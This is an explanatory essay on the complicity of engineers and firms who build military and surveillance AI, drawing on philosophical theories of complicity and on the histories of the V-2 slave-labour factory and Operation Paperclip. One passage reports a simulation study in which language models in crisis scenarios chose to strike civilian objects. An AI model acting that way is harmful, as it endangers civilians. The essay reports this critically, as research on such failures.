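# The moral responsibility of people and companies that build military and surveillance AI, and the precedents of Operation Paperclip and Unit 731

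## What it means to be complicit in a harm

Armies, police forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to match faces, sift intercepted messages and rank possible targets. The people who build these systems rarely carry out the acts that follow. For example, an engineer might write code that scores phone users by their resemblance to known militants, and an officer might then approve a strike on a man with a high score who turns out to have been a shopkeeper. A camera system might match a woman's face to the wrong record, leading the police to jail her for another person's crime. Complicity means blame for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits, so the question in such cases is whether the engineers and the companies that employ them are complicit. The killing or the jailing is called the principal wrong, and the person or body that does it is the principal.

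People who argue about this work often cite two episodes from the 1940s. In Operation Paperclip, the United States hired German engineers after the Second World War, including builders of the V-2 rocket. Unit 731 was a Japanese army unit whose doctors experimented on prisoners in occupied China, and American officials later gave those doctors immunity in exchange for their data. In both episodes, it is easy to confuse the question of what the scientists did during the wrong with the question of what the American state did afterward. Shielding wrongdoers or profiting from a wrong after it has ended is complicity after the fact. Blame for this needs its own argument, since an official who signed a contract in 1946 cannot have helped to cause a death in 1944.

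### Accomplices, partners and bystanders

According to Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), criminal law recognises accessories before and after the fact and people who aid and abet. Aiding and abetting means giving substantial help to a crime with the required state of mind, though lawyers disagree about what that state of mind is. The knowledge standard requires only that the helper knew the help served a crime, while the stricter purpose standard requires that he helped because he wanted the crime to happen.

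The moral notion is looser, and the fullest attempt to define it comes from Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), a short précis of their book, defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or at least potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who join in the wrong are co-principals and are fully responsible for it. People whose involvement has no causal effect are not complicit, and someone who pardons a wrong that is wholly in the past may be an example.

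On that definition, hiring a rocket engineer in 1946 was not complicity in the deaths of the prisoners who had built his rockets, though it may have been wrong for other reasons. A pardon can still contribute to a later crime if it encourages the next offender. The communication scholar Joseph Reagle gives an example in a summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*. If criminals know that a neighbour will not report them, and commit another crime for that reason, the neighbour's silence has helped to cause it. A state that rewards past atrocities may likewise encourage scientists elsewhere to commit new ones.

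The upper boundary of complicity, between accomplice and co-principal, matters more to engineers. Reagle treats a researcher who improves a face-recognition algorithm as a contributor, perhaps a blameless one, to any resulting harm. He treats consultants as co-principals if they customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive government can track innocent people. They share the plan and carry out part of it, like the driver in a bank robbery. So an engineer who works beside the officers and tunes the system to their list may be more than an accomplice.

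### Taking part without making a difference

Each participant in a large project can argue that the result would have been the same without them. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz built his theory of complicity to answer this defence. His central case is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which about 1,000 aircraft and 8,000 crewmen took part. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Peter Levine's account of a talk by Kutz, the same number of people would have died if 999 aircraft had flown. Common sense holds people responsible only for harms to which they made a difference and events they could control. Those two tests would excuse every crewman, leaving nobody responsible for the bombing.

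Kutz rejects both tests. Under his Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer quotes, I am accountable for what others do whenever I intentionally take part in the wrong they do, "independently of the actual difference I make". I am tied to the outcome by a participatory intention, which is an intention to do my part in something a group is doing together. If I buy the wine and you buy the cheese, each of us can truly say "we had a picnic", and neither purchase makes sense without the picnic. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) holds that anyone who intentionally participates is accountable in some form, which varies with the person's position and relation to the victims. Levine would not accuse a single crewman of homicide, but he thinks a crewman who was indifferent to the dead would be morally defective.

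Two of Kutz's examples are close to the case of the AI engineer. In the first, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines sold to poor countries. He dislikes this but keeps working with the company, and Kutz counts him complicit. In the second, a pacifist named Miriam researches a technology likely to end up in weapons, at a university laboratory that the US Defense Department funds. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her daily work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she cannot consistently deny that she is part of it.

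Pauer-Studer finds this reply too dependent on psychology. Some people rationalise so well that they feel no strain between what they do and how they describe it, so a theory that depends on that strain will excuse the best self-deceivers. She proposes asking instead whether the person's account of her job is coherent, given the rules and aims that make up the institution she works for. A basketball player may break a rule now and then, but he cannot reject the rules that define the game and still call himself a player. Similarly, an engineer whose job is to increase the number of targets a system can produce each day cannot coherently call herself a neutral toolmaker, even if she sincerely believes she is one.

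Kutz's inference about the Dresden case is also open to question. He argues that because no crewman made a difference, the link between crewman and harm is not causal. But if ten soldiers fire at a prisoner and any one bullet would have killed him, it is odd to conclude that none of them helped to cause the death. Perhaps an act can help cause something that would have happened anyway. If so, a theory of complicity can require a causal contribution and still apply to the bomber crews.

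Lepora and Goodin require a contribution to the wrong but drop Kutz's condition that the person intend to take part in it. In the fifth chapter of their book, they argue that a person can contribute to a project from outside it. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door, for example, contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. For them, the minimum for complicity is a voluntary contribution by someone who knows that it contributes and that the act it serves is wrong. A person who didn't know these things but could and should have found out also meets the knowledge condition. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, similarly widens Kutz's principle to include people who take part knowingly.

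Both theories count an engineer on a targeting team as complicit, but they disagree about less clear cases. A firm that rents general computing power to an army and has no interest in the war has no obvious participatory intention, but Lepora and Goodin still count it as complicit if it knows what the machines are for. A programmer who worked eagerly on a module that nobody ever switched on took part in the project, but her code did not contribute to any killing, so Kutz has firmer grounds for blaming her than Lepora and Goodin do.

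### How much blame

Complicity comes in degrees, and Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, offer a formula for them, meant as an aid to judgement. Blame for an act of complicity, as the book's sixth chapter has it, is a function of four things:

- the badness of the principal wrong
- the accomplice's responsibility for her own contributory act
- the size of the contribution
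- the extent to which she shares the wrongdoer's purpose

Badness here means how bad the wrong is, regardless of how blameworthy the principal is. In one example, a man forces another to shoot a woman by threatening to kill the shooter's wife. The shooter does the worse act, but because he acts under duress, more of the blame falls on the man who threatened him.

Reagle gives the arithmetic:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

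A person's responsibility depends on whether she acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing and knew that the act was wrong. If any of these is entirely missing, she is not responsible and bears no blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but is not to blame for it. How much someone contributed depends on how essential the help was, how close it was to the harm in the causal chain, whether it could be undone, when it was given, and whether the helper shaped the plan or only followed it.

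An example with invented numbers shows how the factors interact. Suppose a strike kills a family, the badness of that wrong scores 10, and each of the other three factors scores between 0 and 1. One person, an engineer, built the target-ranking software and had read its error reports. Another wrote a general paper on recognising objects in images, and the engineer's team used its method. The paper is upstream research, meaning general work that others later build into a weapon or surveillance system. It is also dual use, because hospitals and car makers use the same method.

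| | Badness | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting engineer | 10 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Author of the vision paper, at publication | 10 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |
| The same author, who learns of the military use and keeps improving the method | 10 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The same author, who also wants such strikes to happen | 10 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.2 |

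On these guesses, the engineer has 36 times the blame of the author. Slightly different guesses would halve or double that ratio, but it is hard to find guesses that give the author more blame while the author remains ignorant. Knowledge would multiply the author's blame by four, even though the paper's contribution stayed the same.

The last row shows a weakness in the formula. Approval of the strikes triples the author's blame only because badness is scored from 0 to 10. On a scale from 0 to 100, the two rows would be 4 and 4.8, so approval would add a fifth, and nothing in the formula determines which scale is right. The second bracket also includes shared purpose but not badness, so approving of a petty theft adds as much blame as approving of a massacre. In a favourable review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, Hugo Slim calls the framework "a bit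 clunky" and values it mainly for the questions it makes people ask.

The responsibility factor troubles junior researchers most. *Abstracted Away* (2026) includes a first-hand account by early-career researchers who had peers working on computer vision and came to fear that any research to improve AI would require complicity. When they raised this, some established colleagues warned them against becoming "merely" the ethics person in their field. Such pressure limits a person's freedom to choose somewhat, but far less than a gun at a bank counter does. These researchers decided that credibility was not worth the complicity.

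A high complicity score does not prove that the person should have refused. Lepora began thinking about the subject after a young soldier in a war zone asked her whether he should use a condom when committing rape, and she said yes. She and Goodin hold that accomplices must justify what they did, and that sometimes they can. Slim gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who supplied the German war effort and saved more than a thousand Jews.

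### "If I don't, someone else will"

Engineers who defend their work often rely on the replaceability argument, which holds that taking part does no harm because someone else would do the same job. The standard example in philosophy is a story that Bernard Williams published in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers him a well-paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, but the older chemist replies that the laboratory will continue without him, and that the job would otherwise go to a contemporary with no scruples who would do the work faster.

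On Williams's reading, utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for well-being, implies that George should accept the job, because his family gains and the weapons are developed more slowly. Williams objected to treating George as a mere means of producing good and bad results, rather than to the calculation itself. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do. Developing chemical weapons would become George's own project if he accepted, but would remain the other chemist's if he refused. Williams argued that requiring George to set aside a conviction around which he has built his life, because other people's plans have changed which act has the best consequences, is an attack on his integrity, by which Williams meant the unity between a person and his actions.

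A utilitarian can fairly reply that George's integrity does nothing for the victims of a faster weapons programme. But the argument that someone else would do the work anyway is weaker than it looks, even judged by consequences alone. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover (1975) observed that it would equally excuse a hired killer or a gas-chamber overseer at Belsen, since someone will always take those jobs. He also identified consequences that the scientist overlooks. A scientist who declines the post can spend his career on useful research that the rival candidate might never have done. His refusal may lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues who respect him, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts and plans to work slowly, he must deceive his employer for years, and the habit may spread to the rest of his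 life. Glover admitted that these considerations do not always outweigh the reasons to accept. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still produce better consequences by taking the job.

Glover gave a separate answer for people whose share in a harm is real but tiny. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. Troubled by conscience, they come back a week later, and this time each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but all the lunches are gone. He concluded that a person who causes a hundredth of a noticeable harm has done a hundredth of that harm, and should not count it as nothing. *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of Pomona College class notes on his essay, records one student's worry that many such fractions are too small to make anyone a wrongdoer.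 That worry applies more to the researcher who wrote the vision paper than to the engineer.

Williams also stipulates that an equally able replacement is waiting, which is uncertain in real cases. Where skills are scarce, one person's refusal may delay or weaken a system, and a whole team's refusal may stop it. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, even a perfect replacement does not cancel the contribution. It makes the contribution less essential, which lowers one input to one factor in their assessment of complicity. For Kutz, the availability of a replacement does not affect accountability at all.

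George has only two choices, but a company, or a researcher with bargaining power, may have a third, which is to accept the work on conditions. One such condition is a red line, a use that the company or person commits in advance not to support. Governments often prefer "any lawful use" terms, which let them use a model for anything they judge legal. A supplier that agrees to such terms voluntarily gives up its means of controlling how the model is used, knowing that the customer will decide which uses are acceptable.

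### Whether weapons work is wrong to begin with

The Australian philosopher John Forge argued in *Designed to Kill* (2012) that weapons research needs a justification even before a weapon is used in a particular wrong, such as a strike on the wrong family. Weapons serve defence and deterrence only because they can harm people. Someone who designs a weapon therefore supplies the means to harm and owes a justification that the designer of a bridge does not. The usual justification is that the weapon will serve a just defence, but the drawings remain usable after the war that excused them, when the government may have changed or an ally may have become an enemy. Forge doubted that a designer could ever give an adequate justification.

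The opposing view starts from self-defence. If a state may fight off an invader, someone must be permitted to make its weapons, and if the threat is grave enough, refusing to make them may wrong the people left undefended. MacIntosh's *The Sniper and the Psychopath* defends the arms industry while conceding that it also serves unjust causes. Much depends on how far a designer can foresee and limit later use. Both sides' arguments are harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model. Its main purpose is not to harm, so Forge's premise does not apply directly. But if a developer adapts the model to choose targets, the premise does apply to that version, and the appeal to national defence must then justify every operation in which the customer uses it.

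### When the machine decides

One further defence applies only to autonomous systems. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn from experience create a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly take the blame for a harm because neither the maker nor the operator could predict or control what the machine would do. Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper *Killer Robots* applied the idea to weapons. Its example is a hypothetical autonomous weapon that deliberately attacks soldiers who have surrendered. The programmer may have warned that the system could choose wrongly, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires someone to answer for such deaths.

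His argument is therefore a reason against deploying the weapon, and it does not excuse the people who deploy it anyway. They knew they were releasing something they could not control, and by Lepora and Goodin's test that knowledge is enough to require them to answer a charge of complicity. A weapon's error rate can also be well known even when no single error can be predicted. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran three then-current language models through 90 simulated crises and found that all three sometimes chose civilian targets. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. Nobody could have predicted which building either model would pick next, but anyone who installed Llama 3.1 when Gemini 2.5 was available would still have chosen the model with the higher rate of strikes on civilian objects.

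Many military systems recommend targets and leave the approval to a person. The difficulty in these cases is less that nobody is responsible than that many people are. In *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, a fierce critique of Israel's conduct of the war, Radeljić (2026) describes responsibility scattered among algorithm designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders, none of whom fully owns the act. He regards this diffusion as a means of evading responsibility. His argument does not depend on his description of the war, since each person who knows what they are contributing to can be blamed, and the involvement of others does not reduce anyone's share to nothing.

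Lawyers have tools for dividing the blame among everyone who contributed to a harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), on civil liability for AI, proposes that each party in the supply chain be held responsible in proportion to how far its intentions shaped the harmful output. If a customer strips the safeguards from a model, liability would shift from the developer towards the customer. The study borrows a rule from American toxic waste law, under which each contributor is presumed liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. It also proposes that a system be presumed defective when it causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the maker shows otherwise, because the maker can see inside the system and the injured person cannot.

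## The V-2 engineers and Operation Paperclip

The SS, the Nazi Party's paramilitary force, ran the camp whose prisoners built Germany's V-2 missile. The engineers who designed the missile visited the factory, adapted the design so that prisoners could assemble it, and asked the SS for more workers. After the war the US Army brought more than a hundred of these engineers to America, along with other German specialists, in a programme it first called Overcast and then Paperclip. American officials then hid much of what the engineers had done, so the case concerns the officials' conduct as well.

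### The factory in the tunnels

The V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile. The German army developed it at Peenemünde, a rocket centre on the Baltic coast, and it first flew successfully in October 1942. Hitler soon approved production, although the missile was not ready and the war in the east had left few men to build it.

Arthur Rudolph, the chief production engineer at Peenemünde, saw SS camp prisoners at work in an aircraft factory and, in a memo of 12 April 1943, recommended using camp prisoners to build the V-2. The first prisoners arrived at Peenemünde on 17 June, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Engineers*. British bombers hit the site two months later. On 25 August Wernher von Braun, the centre's technical director, chaired a staff meeting that recommended moving production underground and using camp labour there.

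Three days after that meeting, the SS trucked 107 prisoners from the Buchenwald concentration camp to tunnels near Nordhausen, in the Harz mountains of central Germany. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp* describes what followed. The new camp, code-named Dora, later became the centre of a separate camp system called Mittelbau. A state-owned company, Mittelwerk, ran the missile factory inside the mountain. Hans Kammler, the SS officer in charge of construction, wanted the tunnels finished before the barracks, so thousands of prisoners slept underground in four-level bunks next to the blasting. Water was scarce, and the toilets were oil barrels cut in half. Prisoners worked twelve-hour days, and pneumonia, tuberculosis, typhoid and dysentery spread among them. The camp registered 5 deaths in September 1943 and 669 in January 1944.

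Missile assembly began in late December 1943. Conditions improved in the spring, when the SS moved the prisoners into barracks and Mittelwerk began to need skilled workers. The company supplied shoes and paid small bonuses in canteen vouchers. In June 1944 it had to issue a confidential order forbidding its German civilian staff to beat prisoners or stab them "with sharp instruments". The SS hanged prisoners for sabotage, often with little proof, though the missile's frequent failures were due more to its unfinished design. It hanged 57 Soviet prisoners on one day in March 1945, after an attempted breakout.

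How many died is uncertain, though the range is narrower than it first appears. The Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *History of the concentration camp* puts the toll at no fewer than 20,000 of the roughly 60,000 people deported there, and calls that estimate conservative. The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Slave Labor* gives figures that add up to only about 15,000:

| Period | Deaths |
|---|---|
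| Tunnel construction, about six months from autumn 1943 (including prisoners sent to die in other camps) | over 6,000 |
| The following seven months | 995 |
| Late December 1944 to late March 1945 | 5,000 |
| Death marches, April 1945 | over 3,000 |

The historian Jens-Christian Wagner estimates that over 8,000 people died in the April evacuations, and the Holocaust museum uses his figure. If it replaces the last line of the table, the total is about 20,000. Almost all the disagreement is therefore about the marches, where deaths are hardest to count.

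The engineers are not responsible for all of those deaths. In March 1945 the Mittelbau system held about 40,000 prisoners, and fewer than 6,000 of those in the main camp worked in production. Most of the rest dug tunnels for other projects. The engineers do bear responsibility for the deaths of the first winter, because those prisoners died converting the mountain into a V-2 factory, on a plan that von Braun's meeting had endorsed.

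### What von Braun and Rudolph did

Von Braun came from a conservative aristocratic family and had wanted since his teens to lead an expedition to the Moon. The historian Michael Neufeld, in *Wernher von Braun and the Nazis* (2019), describes him as having little interest in Nazi ideology but going along at each step. He joined the Party in 1937 after being invited by letter. In 1940 an SS man brought him an invitation from Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to become an officer. His military superior, Walter Dornberger, advised him that refusing would be awkward for the missile programme, and he accepted. By 1943 he held a rank equivalent to major.

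Wernher von Braun visited the Mittelwerk about a dozen times. When a West German court questioned him in 1969, he admitted seeing terrible conditions underground. He never admitted seeing bodies or receiving the sabotage reports that led to hangings.

The most damaging document is a letter von Braun wrote on 15 August 1944 to Albin Sawatzki, who was in charge of technical work at the factory. *Wernher von Braun and Concentration Camp Labor* (Stuhlinger and Neufeld, 2003) includes a translation as part of an argument about the letter's meaning. Sawatzki had suggested putting technically trained prisoners to work on test equipment. Von Braun replied that he had immediately gone to Buchenwald to look for suitable prisoners and had arranged their transfer with the camp commandant. In much of the rest of the letter, he complained about floor space. He wanted the equipment ready by 1 September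 and thought a rivalry between foremen was slowing the work. He also asked for privileges, perhaps civilian clothes, for a French physicist held in the camp, so that the man would be more willing to work independently.

The physicist Charles Sadron, a member of the French resistance, recalled in a 1947 memoir that von Braun had spoken to him courteously, expressed regret about his misery and offered him a place in his laboratory. Sadron refused bluntly. He later learned that von Braun had still tried several times to improve his situation, without success.

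Rudolph played a larger part, and the evidence is clearer. He became technical head of production at the Mittelwerk, where he and other engineers were responsible for the pace and quality of assembly. A company memo of June 1944 required staff to report suspected saboteurs to the SS. Rudolph told American investigators in 1947 that he had attended a hanging of inmates accused of sabotage, according to a later Press Herald account of the Justice Department's files. JTA's *Rocket Engineer Admitted Nazi Crimes to Justice Department* quotes his October 1982 interview with the department, in which he agreed that he had known prisoners were dying of maltreatment. Asked whether he had requested forced labourers, he answered, "Yes, I did." Three years later he told a newspaper that he had not known prisoners were dying.

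### Moral, political and criminal responsibility

The subtitle of Neufeld's 2002 article on von Braun in the *German Studies Review* separates moral, political and criminal responsibility. The separation is useful because the evidence and his verdict are different for each.

The political charge against von Braun is that he lent his talent and his name to the regime. Neufeld calls his service willing but mostly apolitical, and thinks he could probably have found an excuse to decline the SS commission. After the war, von Braun called his Party membership nominal and necessary for his career, and the Army kept his SS rank classified. His conduct was ordinary in that many Germans of his class could have given a similar account, but he had more to answer for than a clerk who joined the Party because he helped arm the state.

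In an interview published by Air & Space as *How Much Did Wernher von Braun Know, and When Did He Know It?* and by Smithsonian Magazine as *A&S Interview*, Neufeld concedes that von Braun could not have done much to help the prisoners in the tunnels. His moral criticism is that von Braun kept working day and night, with total commitment, after seeing them face to face, and even after the secret police had arrested him. Neufeld adds that von Braun did express some remorse about the prisoners in letters from the 1960s and 1970s.

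No court ever charged von Braun, and the argument that he committed crimes rests on documents. Neufeld wrote in 2002 that the letter to Sawatzki might implicate him directly in crimes against humanity, and a letter of November 1943 about using camp labour at engine test sites supports the same conclusion. Neufeld thinks the transfer from Buchenwald probably took place, although nobody can prove it, and he called Sadron's memoir the most exculpatory evidence yet found.

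Ernst Stuhlinger, a physicist who had worked under von Braun at Peenemünde and followed him to America, objected to the criminal charge. He recalled von Braun telling him in August 1944 that he was upset at seeing a French professor in the camp and would try to do something. Von Braun explained years later that he had planned to form a group of scientist-prisoners at the Mittelwerk and then argue for moving it to Peenemünde, where the men could live as prisoners of war. Stuhlinger wrote that von Braun had no power to help the prisoners more generally, and that visitors to the tunnels risked becoming prisoners themselves if they talked.

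Neufeld answered that the letter mentions only a workshop in the tunnels, and that nobody could have turned SS prisoners into prisoners of war, as von Braun must have known. He added that nearly sixty years had passed and that the need to defend von Braun's reputation had influenced later memories. He also argued that even if Stuhlinger was right about the motive, a person with good intentions can share responsibility for an organisation's crimes because of his position in it.

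Stuhlinger's story also weakens the defence that von Braun was powerless, because it requires him to have had enough influence to pick prisoners, settle their transfer with a commandant and ask for privileges on their behalf. That would not have been enough to close the camp, but he was not a bystander. He used his influence for the programme and perhaps also for Sadron.

Coercion is a better defence of what von Braun did late in the war than of what he did earlier. The Gestapo, the secret police, arrested him in March 1944, after he had allegedly talked at a party about Germany's likely defeat and his preference for building a spaceship. He was in danger during his ten days in custody, and fear would explain much of what he did afterwards, but not why he joined the SS in 1940 or chaired the August 1943 meeting. Coercion is an even weaker defence for Rudolph, who joined the Party and its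 storm troopers in 1931, two years before Hitler took power.

Dornberger and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, got von Braun out of Gestapo custody by testifying that the V-2 programme could not do without him. He could therefore hardly argue that someone else would have done the work if he had refused.

For the rest of his life, von Braun said that his real reason for building missiles was his dream of spaceflight. Neufeld believes him, and calls the result a Faustian bargain into which he "sleepwalked". That motive clears von Braun of wanting the prisoners to suffer, but it has no bearing on whether he knew that they did. Knowing is enough under most theories of complicity and under the knowledge standard in law.

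### How the United States hired them

American troops reached Nordhausen on 11 April 1945 and found the sick lying among corpses. The Army made a film about it. Other Army personnel soon arrived to collect missile parts and engineers before the area passed to Soviet occupation. Von Braun had gone south to the Alps, where he surrendered to the Americans on 2 May.

In December 1944, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, made a plan to bring German specialists to the United States. They wanted help with rockets and wanted to keep the specialists out of Soviet hands, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. Operation Overcast began on 19 July 1945 as a temporary arrangement, and von Braun arrived in September.

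Meanwhile, American officials in Germany were trying to deny scientists to the Soviet Union. They drew up lists of names and offered them jobs, extra rations and reopened laboratories. The CIA's *Project Paperclip*, a declassified paper, judges this early denial programme "almost a complete failure", because Washington had no firm policy and immigration rules got in the way. In July 1946 General Joseph McNarney, the American commander in Europe, recommended abandoning the overall plan.

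President Truman approved a larger programme that September, now called Paperclip, which opened the way to permanent immigration. His condition was that it exclude anyone who had been a member of the Nazi Party and more than a nominal participant in its activities, or an active supporter of Nazi militarism. The Allies had used almost the same words at Potsdam in 1945 to decide which Germans should lose public office.

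The Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency (JIOA), a small military office, ran the programme and compiled a dossier on each recruit, duties described in the National Archives' *Records of the Secretary of Defense (RG 330)*. The State and Justice Departments relied on these dossiers to decide who could immigrate. The JIOA wanted the scientists, supplied the evidence on whether they qualified, and altered that evidence.

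Rudolph's file is the best-known example. A 1945 evaluation called him "100% Nazi, dangerous type, security threat". After the JIOA took an interest in him, his dossier recorded nothing to suggest that he was a war criminal or an ardent Nazi. *Nazis in America*, a commentary by the Rutherford Institute, a civil liberties group, gives both versions. Lichtblau (2010) reported in the *New York Times* that in 1949 a senior Justice Department official urged immigration officers to let Rudolph back into the country after a stay in Mexico.

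The director of the JIOA, Navy captain Bosquet Wev, explained his reasoning in letters that staff of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (1995) found in the archives. In April 1948 he wrote that most German scientists had belonged to the Party or one of its affiliates, but that with very few exceptions they had joined because of pressures that affected every German. He called worrying about it now "beating a dead Nazi horse" when the danger was communism, and warned that delay might deliver the scientists to the Russians. Wev had a point about many of his recruits, but Rudolph's date of joining alone should have made him an exception.

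Some objections inside the War Department were about security rather than morality. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime atomic bomb project, wrote in November 1946 that he wanted no foreign physicists near it because he feared its secrets would leak. He did not object to carefully screened physicists who would become citizens.

Georg Rickhey, the former general director of the Mittelwerk company, went to work for the Army Air Forces at Wright Field in Ohio in July 1946. Throughout his time there, he was on the Army's list of men wanted for murder. His job was to translate forty-two boxes of Mittelwerk documents, which an Army war crimes unit wanted as evidence. The Army arrested him after nearly a year and tried him at Dachau with SS men from the Dora camp. The court acquitted him because the trial dealt narrowly with individual mistreatment of prisoners and never considered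 whether running a factory on slave labour was itself a crime.

The number of people who came depends on who is counted. *Did U.S. Cast Blind Eye to Nazi's Past?*, an article kept in the CIA's files, gives a figure of 119 rocket experts. *In The Name Of Scientific Gain, We Whitewashed Nazi Scientists*, The Scientist's review of a book by the journalist Tom Bower, puts the number of recruits at almost 800. The National Archives hold over 1,500 dossiers, including those of people from similar programmes. The advisory committee's staff counted at least 1,600 scientists and dependents up to the early 1970s. Linda Hunt's *Secret Agenda* (1991) counts about 1,600 specialists, plus hundreds more whom the JIOA recruited under other schemes.

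### What came out later

For decades the engineers described Peenemünde as a place of pure technical work, and if von Braun mentioned camp labour he blamed the SS. In the 1960s East Germany tried to publicise his SS membership, with little effect in the West. When von Braun died in 1977, a former head of NASA and an Apollo astronaut eulogised him in Washington, though both of the city's main newspapers carried some moral criticism, as PBS's *Wernher von Braun's Legacy* records.

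In 1979 the Justice Department created an Office of Special Investigations to find and deport Nazis. Its lawyers interviewed Rudolph, who had directed the Saturn V Moon rocket programme for NASA. In 1984 he gave up his citizenship and returned to West Germany to avoid a hearing, but he kept his government pension. A German prosecutor later decided there was no longer enough evidence for a case, and Rudolph died in 1996 without facing a court. His friends in Huntsville, Alabama, where the rocket team had settled, never accepted the accusation. The Christian Science Monitor's *Critics doubt latest US version of rocket scientist's wartime role* reported the dispute in 1985, when two more members of the team were under investigation. Five years later an Ohio congressman, James Traficant, told a group of Rudolph's supporters that a "powerful Jewish lobby" was behind the affair.

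Hunt first published the evidence of the altered files in 1985, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. She had examined more than 130 reports on Paperclip recruits and wrote that officials had changed every one to remove the classification as a security threat. The Justice Department had completed a history of its Nazi cases by 2006, but the full text became public only when former officials leaked it to the *New York Times*, according to the National Security Archive (2010), which had sued for it. The history describes the United States as having been, in small measure, a "safe haven for persecutors". The department replied that the document was an unfinished draft with factual errors and did not represent its official position.

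Hubertus Strughold kept his reputation longest. During the war he had directed the German air force's institute for aviation medicine in Berlin. In 1945 and 1946 he headed the German staff at an American research centre in Germany, where, Hunt writes, more than a hundred German scientists worked under Paperclip. In a 1947 report, American intelligence took his successful career as a sign that he was "in full accord with Nazism", although colleagues described him as indifferent or opposed. Wev gave him a security certificate in 1948. Asked on a civil service form in 1952 whether he had ever belonged to a fascist organisation, Strughold wrote, "Not in my opinion." The US Air Force named a library after him in 1977, and he was known as "the father of space medicine" when he died in 1986.

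The Air Force took Hubertus Strughold's name off its aeromedical library in 1995. A German inquiry reported in 2004 that his institute had put epileptic children in a low-pressure chamber during the war to study the effects of oxygen loss. The International Space Hall of Fame removed him in 2006, and the Space Medicine Association retired the award named after him in 2013. He had always denied any part in Nazi experiments.

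### Whether it was worth the cost

Historians have moved away from both the heroic account of Paperclip and the one in which a few conspirators fooled the government. Brian Crim's *Our Germans* (2018) treats the programme as a product of the new national security state. Military officers pushed it through against stubborn resistance from the State Department, and some recruits helped their own cause by supplying inflated estimates of Soviet capabilities. Monique Laney's *German Rocketeers in the Heart of Dixie* (2015) draws on interviews in Huntsville. White residents had good reason to be grateful to the engineers for the town's growth, but Black residents remembered that segregated Alabama had welcomed recent enemies into schools and neighbourhoods that excluded Black people. Douglas O'Reagan's *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019) compares the American, British, French and Soviet programmes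 and finds that captured documents were worth much less than the victors had hoped, because much technical skill exists only in people and can be moved only by moving them.

O'Reagan's finding is the best argument for Paperclip because it explains why the Army wanted the engineers as well as their blueprints. After the US Navy's Vanguard rocket exploded on its launch pad in December 1957, von Braun's group launched the first American satellite within two months, and its Saturn V later took astronauts to the Moon. Neufeld considers von Braun the most important rocket engineer of the twentieth century.

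However, the Soviet Union also took German rocket engineers, kept them largely separate from its main programme and sent them home in the early 1950s, and it still launched a satellite first. American engineers might likewise have caught up without von Braun, some years later. The argument from necessity is even weaker for the rest of the 1,500. The head of the Air Force's school of aviation medicine wrote in 1951 that the recruits who arrived in 1949 were generally less competent than the first group, and that he would have to weed them out.

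The benefit of denying scientists to Moscow is harder to judge. According to a British government paper reproduced by History Commons, the Americans planned to remove about 1,000 experts and their families "expressly to deny them to a potentially hostile power". But in October 1946 the Soviet authorities moved more than two thousand German specialists east in a single operation, so Paperclip denied them at most part of what they wanted.

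Most of the harm came from the concealment. Officials evaded a president's order, misled the departments responsible for immigration, and kept evidence of mass killing classified. Von Braun received a public career instead of the inquiry that the letter to Sawatzki warranted, and for decades the survivors of Dora got little attention in accounts of the space race. Hiring an engineer was not wrong in itself, but altering his file to get around a rule that barred people like him shielded a suspect, which is a fairly clear case of complicity after the fact. American officials struck a more explicit bargain with the doctors of Unit 731.

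Truman could have changed the rule, or made a public exception for a few men he thought the country needed, and taken the criticism. Defenders of Paperclip may be right that the United States would have lost von Braun under the existing rule without false files. But by using those files, Wev's office decided for Truman and the voters whether the rule should give way.

### Paperclip as a model

Some people still admire the programme as a policy. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed reviving it in *Launching Project Paperclip 2.0 to Recruit Top Scientists*. In that paper Jeremy Neufeld, the institute's director of immigration policy (not the historian Neufeld), argues that a few exceptional people can decide which country leads in a technology, and that China recruits such people deliberately while the United States leaves the job to universities and companies.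 His example is Erdal Arıkan, a Turkish engineer who returned home after earning a doctorate at MIT. The Chinese company Huawei later built his invention, polar codes, into its 5G technology.

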